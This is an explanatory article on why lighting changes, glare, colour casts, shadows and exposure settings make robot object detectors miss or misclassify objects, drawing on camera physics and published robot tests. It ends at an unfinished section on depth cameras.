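# How lighting, reflections and unfamiliar clothing mislead robots' object classifiers, and how to test for it before deployment

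## How a robot's camera turns light into an object label

In *PEBRE*, Kuhlmann, Bugueno-Cordova and colleagues (2026) tested the camera of Pepper, a humanoid service robot. Face-detection software detected a person facing the robot in 29 of 30 frames. When the person stood in front of a bright window, the same software found no face in any of 30 frames.

An object classifier assigns a class, such as "person" or "pallet", to an image or part of one. Most robots use an object detector, which also works out where in the image the objects are. Engineers usually build both by training a neural network on labelled images, and the result tends to work well on images that resemble those. Strong light, shiny surfaces and unusual clothing can all produce images unlike the training images.

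The Pepper test was small (three people) and used an older detector, so its rates may not hold for other robots. The cause of the failures probably applies more widely. Kuhlmann and colleagues concluded from the failed frames that light from the window had saturated the sensor, meaning its pixels had reached their maximum value and recorded no further difference in brightness. A newer webcam on the robot's head did no better at the window, even in a fast mode with shorter exposures.

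### From the light source to the stored image

Light from a lamp or the sun strikes a surface, which absorbs part of it and reflects the rest. The fraction reflected is the surface's reflectance. A lens focuses some of the reflected light onto a sensor, which converts it into an electrical signal. The camera's processor then reduces noise, adjusts the colours and writes the image. Baek, Park and colleagues point out in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) that the sensor's original signal limits what this processing can achieve. If the sensor recorded no difference between a sleeve and the wall behind it, no later step can recover one from that frame.

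Three settings control how bright the image is. A longer shutter time lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. Higher gain (which photographers call ISO) amplifies both the signal and its noise. A wider aperture, the opening in the lens, lets in more light but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. Below, "exposure" means the combined effect of all three.

Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, model a pixel's value as exposure time × gain × the light arriving at the pixel, and they cut off anything above the maximum. For a matte surface, the arriving light is proportional to the light falling on the surface times its reflectance. That gives a simple model:

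$$I = \min(255,\; k \cdot L \cdot R \cdot E)$$

Here $L$ is the light falling on the surface, $R$ its reflectance, $E$ the exposure and $k$ a constant for the camera. The largest value in an 8-bit image is 255.

Suppose that $k \cdot L \cdot E$ comes to 500. A dark jacket with reflectance 0.1 gives a pixel value of 50 and a wall with reflectance 0.4 gives 200, so the wall is four times as bright as the jacket. Now someone opens a door, and four times as much light falls on both while the exposure stays fixed. The jacket rises to 200. The wall ought to reach 800, but the scale ends at 255, and the 4:1 contrast has shrunk to about 1.3:1. Every surface with a reflectance above about 0.13 now has the same value of 255, so a cardboard box in front of that wall would vanish into it. (Most cameras store brightness on a curved scale rather than this linear one, which changes the numbers but doesn't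 remove the ceiling.)

Cutting the exposure to a quarter would restore the values of 50 and 200. Auto exposure attempts this correction. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) reports that standard robot cameras rely on auto exposure to set shutter time, gain and aperture, but that exposure control is often inadequate in low or varying light.

When auto exposure works, it can mask a large change in room lighting. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) dimmed the room around a small robot arm from about 520 lux to 45 (lux measures the light falling on a surface). Mean image brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. This is very likely because both cameras were on auto exposure, though Cowling did not lock the exposure to check.

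Using gain to make up for dim light makes the image noisier. In the noise model that Yan and colleagues use, if image brightness is held constant, the variance of the random noise from the light itself rises in proportion to the gain, and the variance of the sensor's thermal noise rises in proportion to the gain squared. So if the light drops to a quarter and the camera makes up the whole loss with gain, the average pixel values stay the same, but the variance of the light's noise is four times as large and that of the thermal noise sixteen times. Auto exposure is also designed to produce pictures that look good to people, as Baek and colleagues note, and these may not suit a neural network.

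A camera usually has to use one exposure for the whole frame, which limits the range of brightness it can capture. Its dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. *Photometry of Fireballs using High Frame Rate Cameras* (2026) reports that, at a high gain setting, each pixel in one industrial camera holds 3,162 electrons before it is full, and reading it out adds about 21.8 electrons of noise, which makes the range roughly 145:1. Lower gain usually widens the range. But if a sunlit doorway sends that camera 1,000 times as much light as the dark corner beside it, no exposure at this gain captures detail in both, and auto exposure can only shift the loss of detail between the bright and dark areas.

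### From the image to the robot's movement

The object detector takes the finished image and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a person who scores 0.62 in ordinary light scores 0.41 in glare. In glare, the robot doesn't receive the person's box, even though the detector labeled and located the person correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would keep that box, but also any false boxes that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

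Performance at the working threshold is therefore the measure to check. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one collection of driving images, tuned its thresholds on similar images and tested it on a different collection. Most of its errors on the different collection were missed objects. Tuning thresholds on familiar images does not guarantee any particular miss rate on unfamiliar ones.

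Next, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object, and it typically keeps tracking the object through a few frames without a detection. This works well when misses are random. If a detector missed a person in 30% of frames, independently each time, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about six in a million. Misses under steady glare are not independent, because the glare that hides a person in one frame also hides them in the next, as happened at the window, where all the Pepper frames were misses.

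Planning software then predicts what the tracked objects will do and picks a movement, which low-level controllers carry out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) summarizes the whole sequence as sense, understand, decide and act.

### Distribution shift and covariate shift

Write $X$ for an image and $Y$ for its correct label. The training data come from a joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$ and the data that the robot meets at work from $P_{\text{use}}(X,Y)$. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as the case where

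$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X) \quad \text{but} \quad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{use}}(Y \mid X)$$

The images change, but their correct labels stay the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that an image depends on both the object and incidental features such as lighting, while its label depends only on the object.

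An object of a class never seen in training is a different problem. Suppose a warehouse robot's only labels are person, pallet and forklift. A pallet in a patch of sunlight is still a pallet, so a better classifier could label it correctly. If a dog walks in, all three labels are wrong and the best available output is "unknown". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift for such new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift, such as the change in lighting on the pallet, as separate axes. A robot can meet both at once, for example if the dog arrives at dusk.

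Clipping fits the formal definition of covariate shift rather badly, because that definition requires the probability of a label given the pixels to stay the same. Suppose that uniformly white patches in the training images nearly always showed walls. In a sunlit doorway, the same white patch may be a person's shirt whose detail has been lost, so the probability of "person" given that patch has changed. Baek and colleagues, who photographed the same pictures with a real camera under many settings, found that some of their images had completely lost essential visual features. More training can't help much with those images, but changing the exposure might.

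### Why the classifier fails, and why its confidence can stay high

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels on the training images. It strengthens any cue that helps, whether or not the cue has much to do with the object. If most people in the training images are dark upright shapes on a bright floor, "dark and upright" identifies them nearly as well as a proper description of a person would, and training doesn't push the network to learn anything better. The "dark and upright" cue fails when the floor is dark or the clothes are bright.

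Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested which cues matter by removing one kind of information at a time from photographs in 16 everyday categories. To break up local outlines, they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. With standard training, the widely used image classifier ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its original accuracy on the shuffled images, while human volunteers kept 76%. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture and 92% when they removed colour.

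The experiment revises an influential 2019 claim by Geirhos and colleagues that networks of this type rely mainly on texture. It also suggests that the reliance on outlines isn't fixed. With a modern training recipe, the same network kept 62% after shuffling, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. MobileNetV3, which is small enough to suit a robot's onboard computer, did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on all three counts. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because the photographs were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence and the experiment did not vary the lighting. But the heavy dependence on outlines is worrying, because outlines disappear when a jacket and a wall both approach a pixel value of 255.

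One might hope that the confidence score would fall when the cues do. Part of the reason it may not is arithmetic. Many classifiers convert their raw outputs $z_i$ into confidences with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which only compares the classes with one another. Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for person, pallet and forklift give "person" a confidence of 94%. Outputs of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same 94%, even though the output for every class has dropped by ten. Many detectors score each class separately and avoid this particular trap. Their scores still come from fitting the training images, and nothing ties them to accuracy elsewhere.

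A detector is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a shift often breaks this match, so wrong boxes can score too high and pass the threshold, or correct boxes can score too low and be removed. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives varying light as an example of a covariate shift and notes that calibration on the original data often fails to carry over.

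The best numbers here come from a somewhat different shift than a change in lighting. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on new subtypes of classes they already knew, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16. It's unclear whether a change in lighting opens an equally large gap between accuracy and confidence, but if it does, a confidence threshold will stop far fewer errors than its designers expect.

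### Missed objects, wrong classes and phantom objects

A missed object is usually the most dangerous error for a moving robot, because the planner treats the object's space as free and the robot drives or reaches into it. The standard measure of this error is recall, the share of objects of a class that the system finds. The miss rate is one minus recall.

A robot that assigns the wrong class has detected an object but follows the wrong rule for it. A mobile robot that labels a person "pallet" will probably still steer around them, perhaps too closely and too fast, but a robot built to lift pallets may try to lift the person. Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, cites press reports from 2023 that a robot crushed a man to death after mistaking him for a box of vegetables. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes harmless errors of the same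 kind, in which home-security cameras labelled people as bears and turkeys.

A phantom object is a detection of something that isn't there, and it makes the robot brake, swerve or stop for no reason. The same newspaper article mentions cameras that reported window reflections as a possible intruder. Phantoms can be dangerous because a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind, and staff who get tired of false stops may raise the detection threshold, which produces more misses. Other light-based sensors have the problem too. *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) found that a bright halogen lamp sharply raised the false alarm rate of a robot arm's proximity sensors, which time pulses of light and don't use a camera classifier.

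The same mistake can count as both a miss and a false alarm. When a classifier labels a person "pallet", it adds a miss for people and a false alarm for pallets, so a single accuracy figure does not show which of these errors a robot makes.

### Why "the car did not brake" does not locate the fault

Suppose a car with automatic braking runs into a test target. The classifier may be to blame, but so may almost anything else in the chain:

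- The sensor saturated, and the image contained nothing to classify.
- The detector found the target but gave it the wrong class, or a score below the threshold.
- The tracker lost the target, or had not yet confirmed it.
- The planner predicted that the target would be out of the way in time.
- Everything worked, but too late for the car's speed.

In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began to examine Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By the time it upgraded the case to a full engineering analysis, NHTSA had counted nine crashes. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that in some of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". "Never detected" suggests a fault in the sensor, the detector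 or the threshold, while "lost track of" suggests a fault in the tracker, or a detector that stopped finding the vehicle partway through. The defect NHTSA named is in another component, the degradation detection, which should notice during driving when the camera image has become too poor to rely on and warn the driver.

Good outcomes are just as ambiguous. Cowling's robot arm completed its task in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light, but its cameras had produced hardly any dark images, so the result doesn't show that its software can handle them. Cars can likewise brake correctly because a radar made up for a classifier's miss. Braking tests with safety clothing record only what the car did, so they need the same care.

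Hodge and colleagues describe how safety engineers use the safety requirements for the whole system to derive requirements for each component, such as the pedestrian detector, which they can then test separately. Testing a component this way after a failure requires saved records of the camera images, the detector's boxes before the threshold removed any, the tracks and the planned movements. An engineer can then run the stored images through the detector again and check whether it ever produced a box for the person.

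## Changes in the level, colour and direction of light

A warehouse usually has less light at dusk than at noon, and the light comes from ceiling lamps instead of through the doors, which changes its colour and direction. In the pixel model from the previous section, $I = \min(255, k \cdot L \cdot R \cdot E)$, a change in level multiplies the light on every surface by the same factor. A change in colour multiplies the red, green and blue light by different factors. A change in direction gives each patch of surface its own factor, which depends on which way the patch faces and what blocks the light.

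A camera can often correct for a change in light level by adjusting its exposure, and for a change in colour by rescaling its colour channels, but it has no setting that corrects for a change in the light's direction.

### Level: noise, blur and badly chosen exposure

Light reaches a sensor at random moments, so if a pixel collects $N$ electrons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from frame to frame. Before readout noise is added, this variation is 3% of the signal at 1,000 electrons and 32% at 10.

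A longer exposure collects more electrons but increases motion blur. The length of the blur is the object's speed in the image times the exposure time. An object that crosses a 346-pixel-wide image in two seconds blurs across about 2 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure and 52 pixels in a 300-millisecond exposure.

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, measured the effect on a robot arm with a camera of that width on its wrist. A vision-language-action model controlled the arm. This is a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so the tests measured task completion, not whether a classifier chose the right label. On a pick-and-place task, the arm scored 100% at an effective exposure of 100 milliseconds, 40% at 300 and 0% at 1,000. These exposures are very long, because a camera running at 30 frames per second can't exceed about 33 milliseconds.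 But a person walking close to a mobile robot may cross the image much faster, and would then blur just as badly at a shorter exposure.

Auto exposure can also set the wrong exposure. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* explains that auto exposure aims for an average pixel value of about 50% of the maximum, regardless of what the robot needs to see. Suppose a person in dark clothing with reflectance 0.05 fills a tenth of the frame, and a grey wall with reflectance 0.2 fills the rest. An exposure that brings the average to 128 gives the clothing a value of about 35. If the wall is white, with reflectance 0.8, auto exposure reduces the exposure to keep the same average, and the clothing drops to about 9 even though the lighting is the same. A brightly lit background has the same effect as a white wall, even before any pixel saturates.

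In real darkness, auto exposure cannot adjust far enough. The NightHawk team sent a four-legged robot through a 66-metre drainage pipe under the Erie Canal and measured for how many frames its software could track the small, distinctive image patches that robots use to navigate. With auto exposure alone, the average was 2.3 frames. A lamp at full power raised that to 4.7, although reflections from the wet walls tinted the images green. Adjusting the lamp and the exposure together raised it to 6.9, but each adjustment took about 20 seconds.

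### How many people detectors find in low light

Recent tests of person detectors have found very different losses in low light. The worst figures come from *AegisBench* (2026), which tested detectors for aerial search and rescue. Over three training runs, recall fell from between 0.87 and 0.89 on clean images to between 0.18 and 0.23 at the mildest of three levels of artificial darkening. On real night images, a detector found 2 of 759 people. Those images probably differed from the training images in other ways too, so darkness may not explain the whole loss. The detector with the strictest threshold performed best under artificial darkening, so a badly set threshold doesn't explain the drop there.

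*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) compared an ordinary colour camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen instead of whole frames. The two did about equally well in bright scenes, but in low light the colour camera's detector found 38% of people and the best event-camera detector found 69%. The ordinary camera and its software therefore missed many people who were detectable. The colour detector's confidence scores also tended to be too low, so a lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed people. Its average precision for people in low light, which combines recall with the share of boxes that are correct across many thresholds, was still lower (48.5% against 66.8%).

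Both comparisons mix the effect of losing light with the effect of darkening the stored image. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Making the Discrete Continuous*. They took raw sensor images of 500 well-lit people and simulated dimmer light, with noise realistic for that sensor. In one version they left the gain unchanged, so the picture went dark, and in the other they raised it to compensate, roughly as auto exposure would. The table gives the detector's mean average precision, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how well a box must fit.

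| Average electrons per pixel on the person | Gain left alone | Gain raised to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Both versions contain the same amount of light, so at 11 electrons most of the loss came from the low pixel values and only a little from noise. It's a bit odd that multiplying the pixel values affects a neural network so much, and Pais and colleagues question the detector's robustness for this reason. Low light may therefore do much less harm while the camera can still brighten the image.

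On real photographs taken with automatic camera settings, the same detector scored between 0.28 and 0.35 at every light level. These scores don't rule out a sharp drop in very low light, because the darkest group averaged together everyone between 3 and 34 electrons. The person's size in the image mattered far more. The detector scored 0.11 on the smallest people and 0.36 on the next group up. Distant people tend to be both small and dim, so if a test doesn't hold size fixed, the effect of distance can easily be mistaken for an effect of light.

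The apparent size of people and the brightness of the images probably explain much of the disagreement with *AegisBench*. People seen from the air look small, and darkening images artificially without raising the gain to match would produce the kind of image on which the detector tested by Pais and colleagues also failed. Training matters too. Zhai and colleagues trained one model on demonstrations at 200, 100, 75 and 40 lux and another only on demonstrations at 200 lux, then tested both with the camera's gain and exposure fixed.

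| Light in the room | Score, trained at four light levels | Score, trained at 200 lux only |
|---|---|---|
| 75 lux | 100% | 65% |
| 40 lux | 80% | 30% |
| 30 lux | 35% | 0% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 0% |

Training on dimmer scenes helped until the images were nearly black, when it stopped making a difference. The task was still possible at that point, since the arm scored 90% at 20 lux when data from an event camera was added. *AegisBench* similarly reports that only part of its lost recall was recovered, and suggests that a real share of the loss may be due to the limits of the sensor. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) recommends adding an infrared camera or a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) rather than trying to repair the dark image.

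These results don't establish 30 lux as a general danger threshold. Zhai and colleagues used a camera with such low gain that its images averaged only about 60 out of 255 in brightness even at 200 lux, and each score is based on ten object positions. Cowling's robot arm lost almost no performance at 45 lux, very likely with help from auto exposure.

*PaniCar* (2025) found that four detectors' confidence when detecting a parked or driving car stayed high at light levels down to 0 lux, as long as no emergency lights were flashing. This is somewhat reassuring, but confidence doesn't measure recall. Some light must also have come from the car even when the surroundings measured 0 lux, or the camera would have recorded nothing. A robot looking for a person in dark clothing can't count on such light.

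### What SenseShift6D adds about camera settings

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SenseShift6D*, photographed six household objects in a darkroom at five lamp levels, using auto exposure and combinations drawn from 13 exposure times and 9 gains. They measured how well software could estimate each object's position and orientation. They didn't test whether it could name the object, and in the main tests they gave it the object's true outline. The results therefore describe a step that follows detection and that a robot needs for grasping.

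HiPose, one of the programs tested, had been trained on these objects with the lamps at 50%. With auto exposure, its average score was 81 out of 100 at both 50% and 25%, where a higher score means more accurate poses. At 5%, the average fell to 49, but the drop varied widely between objects. Between 25% and 5%, the score fell from 74 to 72 for a Pringles tube and from 86 to 6 for a toy duck.

At the 5% level, the best single manual setting brought both the overall score and the duck's score back up to 76. So the camera could capture what HiPose needed even in that light, but auto exposure had failed to do so. Han and colleagues picked the setting by looking at the test results, which inflates its score somewhat. The setting also included the best mode for the camera's depth sensor, but changing the depth mode alone, even separately for every scene, raised the overall score only to 54. These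 results are not a reason to switch auto exposure off, because across all five lamp levels it scored 75 and the best fixed setting scored 65.

Three programs trained on large collections of other objects lost less, between 4 and 9 points, when the light fell from the 50% level to the 5% level. Of the three programs trained on these objects, two improved a good deal when their training included real photographs taken at many settings, and the third improved only slightly. Training on digitally altered images was less reliable and made the third program worse.

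Han and colleagues also noticed that their camera's auto exposure depended on the gain used for the previous frame, so brightness jittered between shots of an unchanged scene. They averaged four or five shots to remove the jitter. A working robot normally has to act on single frames, so its results may be less steady than theirs.

### Colour: objects that match the light, and white balance

A colour camera stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and each value depends on how much of that colour the lamp supplies. For example, in white light, a red cube that reflects 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue might have the values (200, 25, 25), and a white table that reflects 80% of all three might have (200, 200, 200). In purely red light both become (200, 0, 0), so the robot can't distinguish the cube from the table by colour. A green cube and a blue cube that each reflect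 10% of red light both become (25, 0, 0), so the robot can still see them against the table but can't tell them apart. Real lamps and camera filters are less pure than this, so some difference usually remains.

White balance compensates for the colour of the light by multiplying each colour channel by its own factor, so that white and grey surfaces come out neutral. If a lamp gives half as much blue light as red, the camera should double the blue values, which also doubles the noise in them. In purely red light the blue values are zero, so multiplying them cannot restore the missing colour.

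The camera also has to estimate the colour of the light from the image. A simple method assumes that the colours in the scene average to grey, which fails when one colour dominates. If orange shelving fills most of the frame, the camera adds blue to everything, including any person standing there. Measurements that isolate the effect of white balance errors on a robot's detector are hard to find. The experiment by Burgert and colleagues suggests that the effect may be modest for everyday objects, since removing colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly. This doesn't apply to a robot that sorts parts by colour.

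### Direction: shadows and false edges

A matte surface looks brightest when it faces the light and darker as it turns away. Light from the left gives a cardboard box one bright side and one dark side, with a sharp edge between them. Light from straight ahead can make both sides equally bright, so the edge disappears.

Shadows cause more trouble, because they create edges where there is no object. Suppose $k \cdot L \cdot E$ is 400 in full light and 100 in shadow. A pale floor with reflectance 0.4 has a value of 160 in the light and 40 in the shadow. A dark box with reflectance 0.1 in full light also has a value of 40, so brightness alone can't distinguish the box from the shadow. A shadow can also hide a real edge. If a pale box in shadow sits next to a dark floor in full light, both have a value of 40. Changing the exposure doesn't help, because it scales both values by the same factor.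 Standard classifiers depend heavily on outlines, so both effects probably cause errors, though the detector can often use texture, colour and the shape of the shadow as well.

### RoboLight: all three changes on a real robot

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLight*, built a curtained enclosure around a robot arm and lit it with eight lamps whose colour and brightness they could program. They designed one task to expose each kind of change:

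- Colour: the robot stacks a red, a green and a blue cube under light of different colours.
- Direction: it hangs a dark ring on a small stand, with the lamps throwing shadows from different sides.
- Level: it picks out three silver objects (one matte, one glossy, one metallic) from among matte black ones, at 140, 700 or 1,400 lux.

For each random arrangement of the objects, a person guided the arm through the task once, and the robot then replayed that movement under every lighting condition for the task. The replays of each movement therefore differ only in lighting, apart from small slips. This produced 2,800 recordings in 14 sets of 200, one for each lighting condition.

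To get more conditions without more recording, Jin and colleagues relied on the fact that light adds up. If $I_1$ is the image with only lamp 1 on and $I_2$ the image with only lamp 2 on, the image with both on is $I_1 + I_2$. They could therefore mix two recordings frame by frame,

$$I_\lambda = \lambda I_1 + (1-\lambda) I_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

and by moving $\lambda$ in steps of 0.01 they produced 196,000 synthetic recordings. This works only on the sensor's raw values. Finished images store brightness on a curve, and averaging them gives the wrong answer. With a typical curve, two pixels that received 4% and 64% of the maximum light should average to a stored value of about 156, but averaging the stored values gives 134. The method also breaks down wherever a raw pixel has saturated.

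As a check, they trained the robot's control software once on real recordings and once on synthetic ones for the same lighting. Across the three tasks, the robot succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts with real data and 34 of 60 with synthetic data. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but the robot succeeded less often with synthetic data on all three tasks.

They then changed the light from what the software had trained on. For the stacking task they report how many attempts succeeded and how far the robot misjudged the position of a cube when it closed its gripper:

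| Light during the test | Complete stacks in 20 attempts | Average error for the red cube |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 14 | 11.8 mm |
| Blue light halved | 8 | 15.6 mm |
| Right-hand lamps halved | 2 | 26.9 mm |
| All lamps halved | 4 | 24.6 mm |

Most failures began with the gripper closing on nothing. The robot was misjudging where the cube was, and the test doesn't show whether it could still have identified it. Jin and colleagues describe colour as the change that lowered success most consistently across the three tasks. But in the stacking task, which they designed to expose the effect of colour, halving the blue light lowered success the least. With 20 attempts per condition, the drop from 14 successes to 8 might be chance, but the drop to 2 almost certainly isn't. The results don't establish how the three lighting changes rank.

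The three changes are also imperfectly separated. The red, green and blue sets in the dataset measure 172, 335 and 72 lux, so they differ in level as well as colour, and halving the blue light also lowers the level. Halving the light ruined a task in Jin and colleagues' tests, while an 11-fold drop barely affected Cowling's arm. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues set the exposure by calibration, so the camera didn't compensate. They had also trained their software under a single lighting condition per task.

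### RoboChallenge's evidence that large models are robust

Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, are less concerned about lighting. They run a service that lets researchers test control software on real robot arms, and they choose not to control the lighting in their facility, though they acknowledge that it may change from day to day. In their experience, vision-language-action models with billions of parameters are "inherently more robust against perturbations and distractions", and changes in the background or environment don't alter the results much.

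This view deserves some weight because the people who hold it have watched a lot of robots. Large models were trained on far more varied images than the software in RoboLight, and they may well be able to handle ordinary changes in room light.

Their demonstration is very weak, however. They took one camera input from a typical run, altered or corrupted it by hand in several ways, and plotted the models' planned movements for each version. The plots largely matched, but no robot moved in this test and nobody changed the physical lighting. They describe the alterations as background changes and occlusions, and don't state whether any of them changed the brightness, colour or shadows in the image. Hand editing also leaves out the noise, blur and exposure errors that a camera adds in bad light. The closeness of the match is hard to judge without a scale, because in the stacking test about 15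 millimetres of extra error separated a robot that usually succeeded from one that usually failed.

Their day-to-day experience is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Yakefu and colleagues report that success rates on the same task, with the same model and props, can swing from 0% to 100% between runs. With that much variation, ten attempts per task wouldn't reveal a moderate effect of lighting unless someone set out to measure it. Zhai and colleagues found a collapse in low light, but in a much smaller model of the same general type (about half a billion parameters), so their result doesn't refute the claim about large models either.

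RoboChallenge already has most of what a proper lighting test needs. Its staff reset each scene by overlaying a reference photograph on the live camera view and moving the objects until the two match. They could repeat the same starting positions with the lamps dimmed, tinted or moved to one side to see whether the larger models really cope with changes in light.

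## Direct sunlight and other glare

Glare occurs when light shines into the lens, either directly from its source or reflected off a shiny surface. It saturates part of the image or lowers contrast across the whole image. The sun is the strongest source most robots encounter. Esfahani and Wang (2021) point out in *Robust Glare Detection* that lamps also cause glare indoors and at night, and that glare looks different from one camera to the next, partly because it depends on shutter speed and exposure.

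### What a strong light does to an image

When the sun is high in a clear sky, its disc has a brightness of about 1.6 billion candelas per square metre. A white wall in full sunlight has about 25,000, so any exposure that shows the wall will saturate the disc. The saturated disc alone does little harm because it is only half a degree across and covers about a hundred pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree view.

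More of the harm comes from light that strays inside the lens. Dust, fingerprints, scratches and the glass itself scatter a small share of the sunlight across the whole sensor, which adds a veil of brightness to the image. Take a camera with a view of 60 by 45 degrees that scatters 1% of the sun's light evenly. The disc fills just under one ten-thousandth of the frame, so the veil $V$ comes to about 1,400 candelas per square metre. A wall in the shade might have a brightness $W$ of 1,270, and a dark jacket in front of it a brightness $J$ of 320. Without the veil, the wall is four times as bright as the jacket. With the veil, the ratio falls to

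$$\frac{W+V}{J+V} = \frac{1270+1400}{320+1400} \approx 1.6$$

Software can estimate an even veil and subtract it, but the random noise from the extra light remains. In this example, the noise on the jacket more than doubles. Cleaning the lens reduces the scatter. A hood helps when the sun is just outside the frame, where it can still cause a veil, but not once the sun is in view.

Some of the light also bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and forms ghost images, often a row of pale discs on the line from the sun through the centre of the frame. If two surfaces each reflect 0.5% of the light, the ghost gets 0.0025% of it. A ghost in sharp focus would still have a brightness of 40,000 candelas per square metre, more than the sunlit wall, though most ghosts are out of focus and much dimmer. They move across the image as the robot turns, so a tracker could follow one as if it were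 a moving object. Esfahani and Wang describe circular marks and hard edges of this kind, which can mislead software that estimates a robot's own movement by matching details between frames.

Auto exposure then darkens everything else, as it does in front of a white wall. If bright sky fills half the frame and is 20 times as bright as the shaded ground in the other half, the sky gets a pixel value of about 244 and the ground 12. A person in the shade who is a quarter as bright as the ground gets a value of 3, which leaves almost no detail for a detector to use.

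### The dynamic range needed at a doorway

Engineers usually give a camera's dynamic range in decibels:

$$\text{dynamic range in dB} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{brightest recordable light}}{\text{darkest recordable light}}$$

Each additional 20 dB multiplies the ratio by ten, so a ratio of 1,000:1 is 60 dB and 1,000,000:1 is 120 dB. The industrial camera mentioned earlier has a range of 145:1 at high gain, or about 43 dB.

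Suppose a robot is about to drive out of a dim warehouse into full sun. The relative brightness of each surface is the light falling on it multiplied by its reflectance.

| Surface | Light on it (lux) | Reflectance | Relative brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark jacket, indoors | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| White wall, indoors | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Dark jacket, outdoors | 100,000 | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| White wall, outdoors | 100,000 | 0.8 | 80,000 |

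The brightest surface is 32,000 times as bright as the darkest, a range of 90 dB. A camera with a 60 dB range can't capture both sides of the door in one exposure. If the exposure is set so that the indoor wall is just below the maximum, everything in the sun saturates, even the dark jacket. If it is set for the outdoor wall instead, the camera can't record any brightness below 80, and every surface in the warehouse is darker than that.

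A robot approaching the door from inside has mostly dark surfaces in view, so its auto exposure will tend to suit the warehouse interior. A person standing just outside is then too overexposed to see. The exposure adapts as the doorway fills more of the frame, but if this takes half a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres before it has a usable image. Slowing the robot at the door is a crude but sensible way to reduce that distance.

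A 120 dB camera could cover all four surfaces with about 30 dB to spare. It needs some of that margin because the darkest light a camera can record is usually defined as the level at which the signal is no stronger than the noise, and a detector needs a clearer signal than that to make out a sleeve.

### Sensors that combine several exposures

Many cameras extend their range by taking a long and a short exposure in quick succession. For each pixel they keep the long exposure unless it has saturated, in which case they use the short one. A sensor whose pixels hold 10,000 electrons, with 10 electrons of readout noise, has a range of 60 dB. Adding an exposure one hundredth as long extends this by 40 dB, to 100 dB. That would cover the doorway, but with little margin for the dark jacket.

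The method works less well when something moves between the two exposures. If the exposures are 20 milliseconds apart and a person crosses the image at 500 pixels per second, the person shifts 10 pixels between them. Where the combined image switches from one exposure to the other, an arm may appear twice or lose part of its outline. Some sensors avoid this by putting a more sensitive and a less sensitive light detector in each pixel and exposing both at once.

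Noise also jumps at the brightness where the camera switches from the long exposure to the short one. A surface that nearly fills the long exposure collects about 10,000 electrons, with noise of about 1%. A slightly brighter surface saturates the long exposure, so the camera uses the short one, which collects only about 100 electrons and has noise of about 14%. A person at that brightness looks grainy even though darker parts of the scene look clean.

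Many LED lights switch on and off faster than people can see. A very short camera exposure can fall entirely within the off phase, so a warning light that looks lit to a worker may be dark in the image.

Multiple exposures can't remove scattered light, because it reaches the sensor already mixed with light from the scene. A camera rated at 120 dB may therefore perform far worse behind a dusty lens. If the detector accepts ordinary 8-bit images, the camera must also compress the wide range of brightness into 256 levels, and the result may look quite unlike the detector's training images.

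### Depth cameras in sunlight

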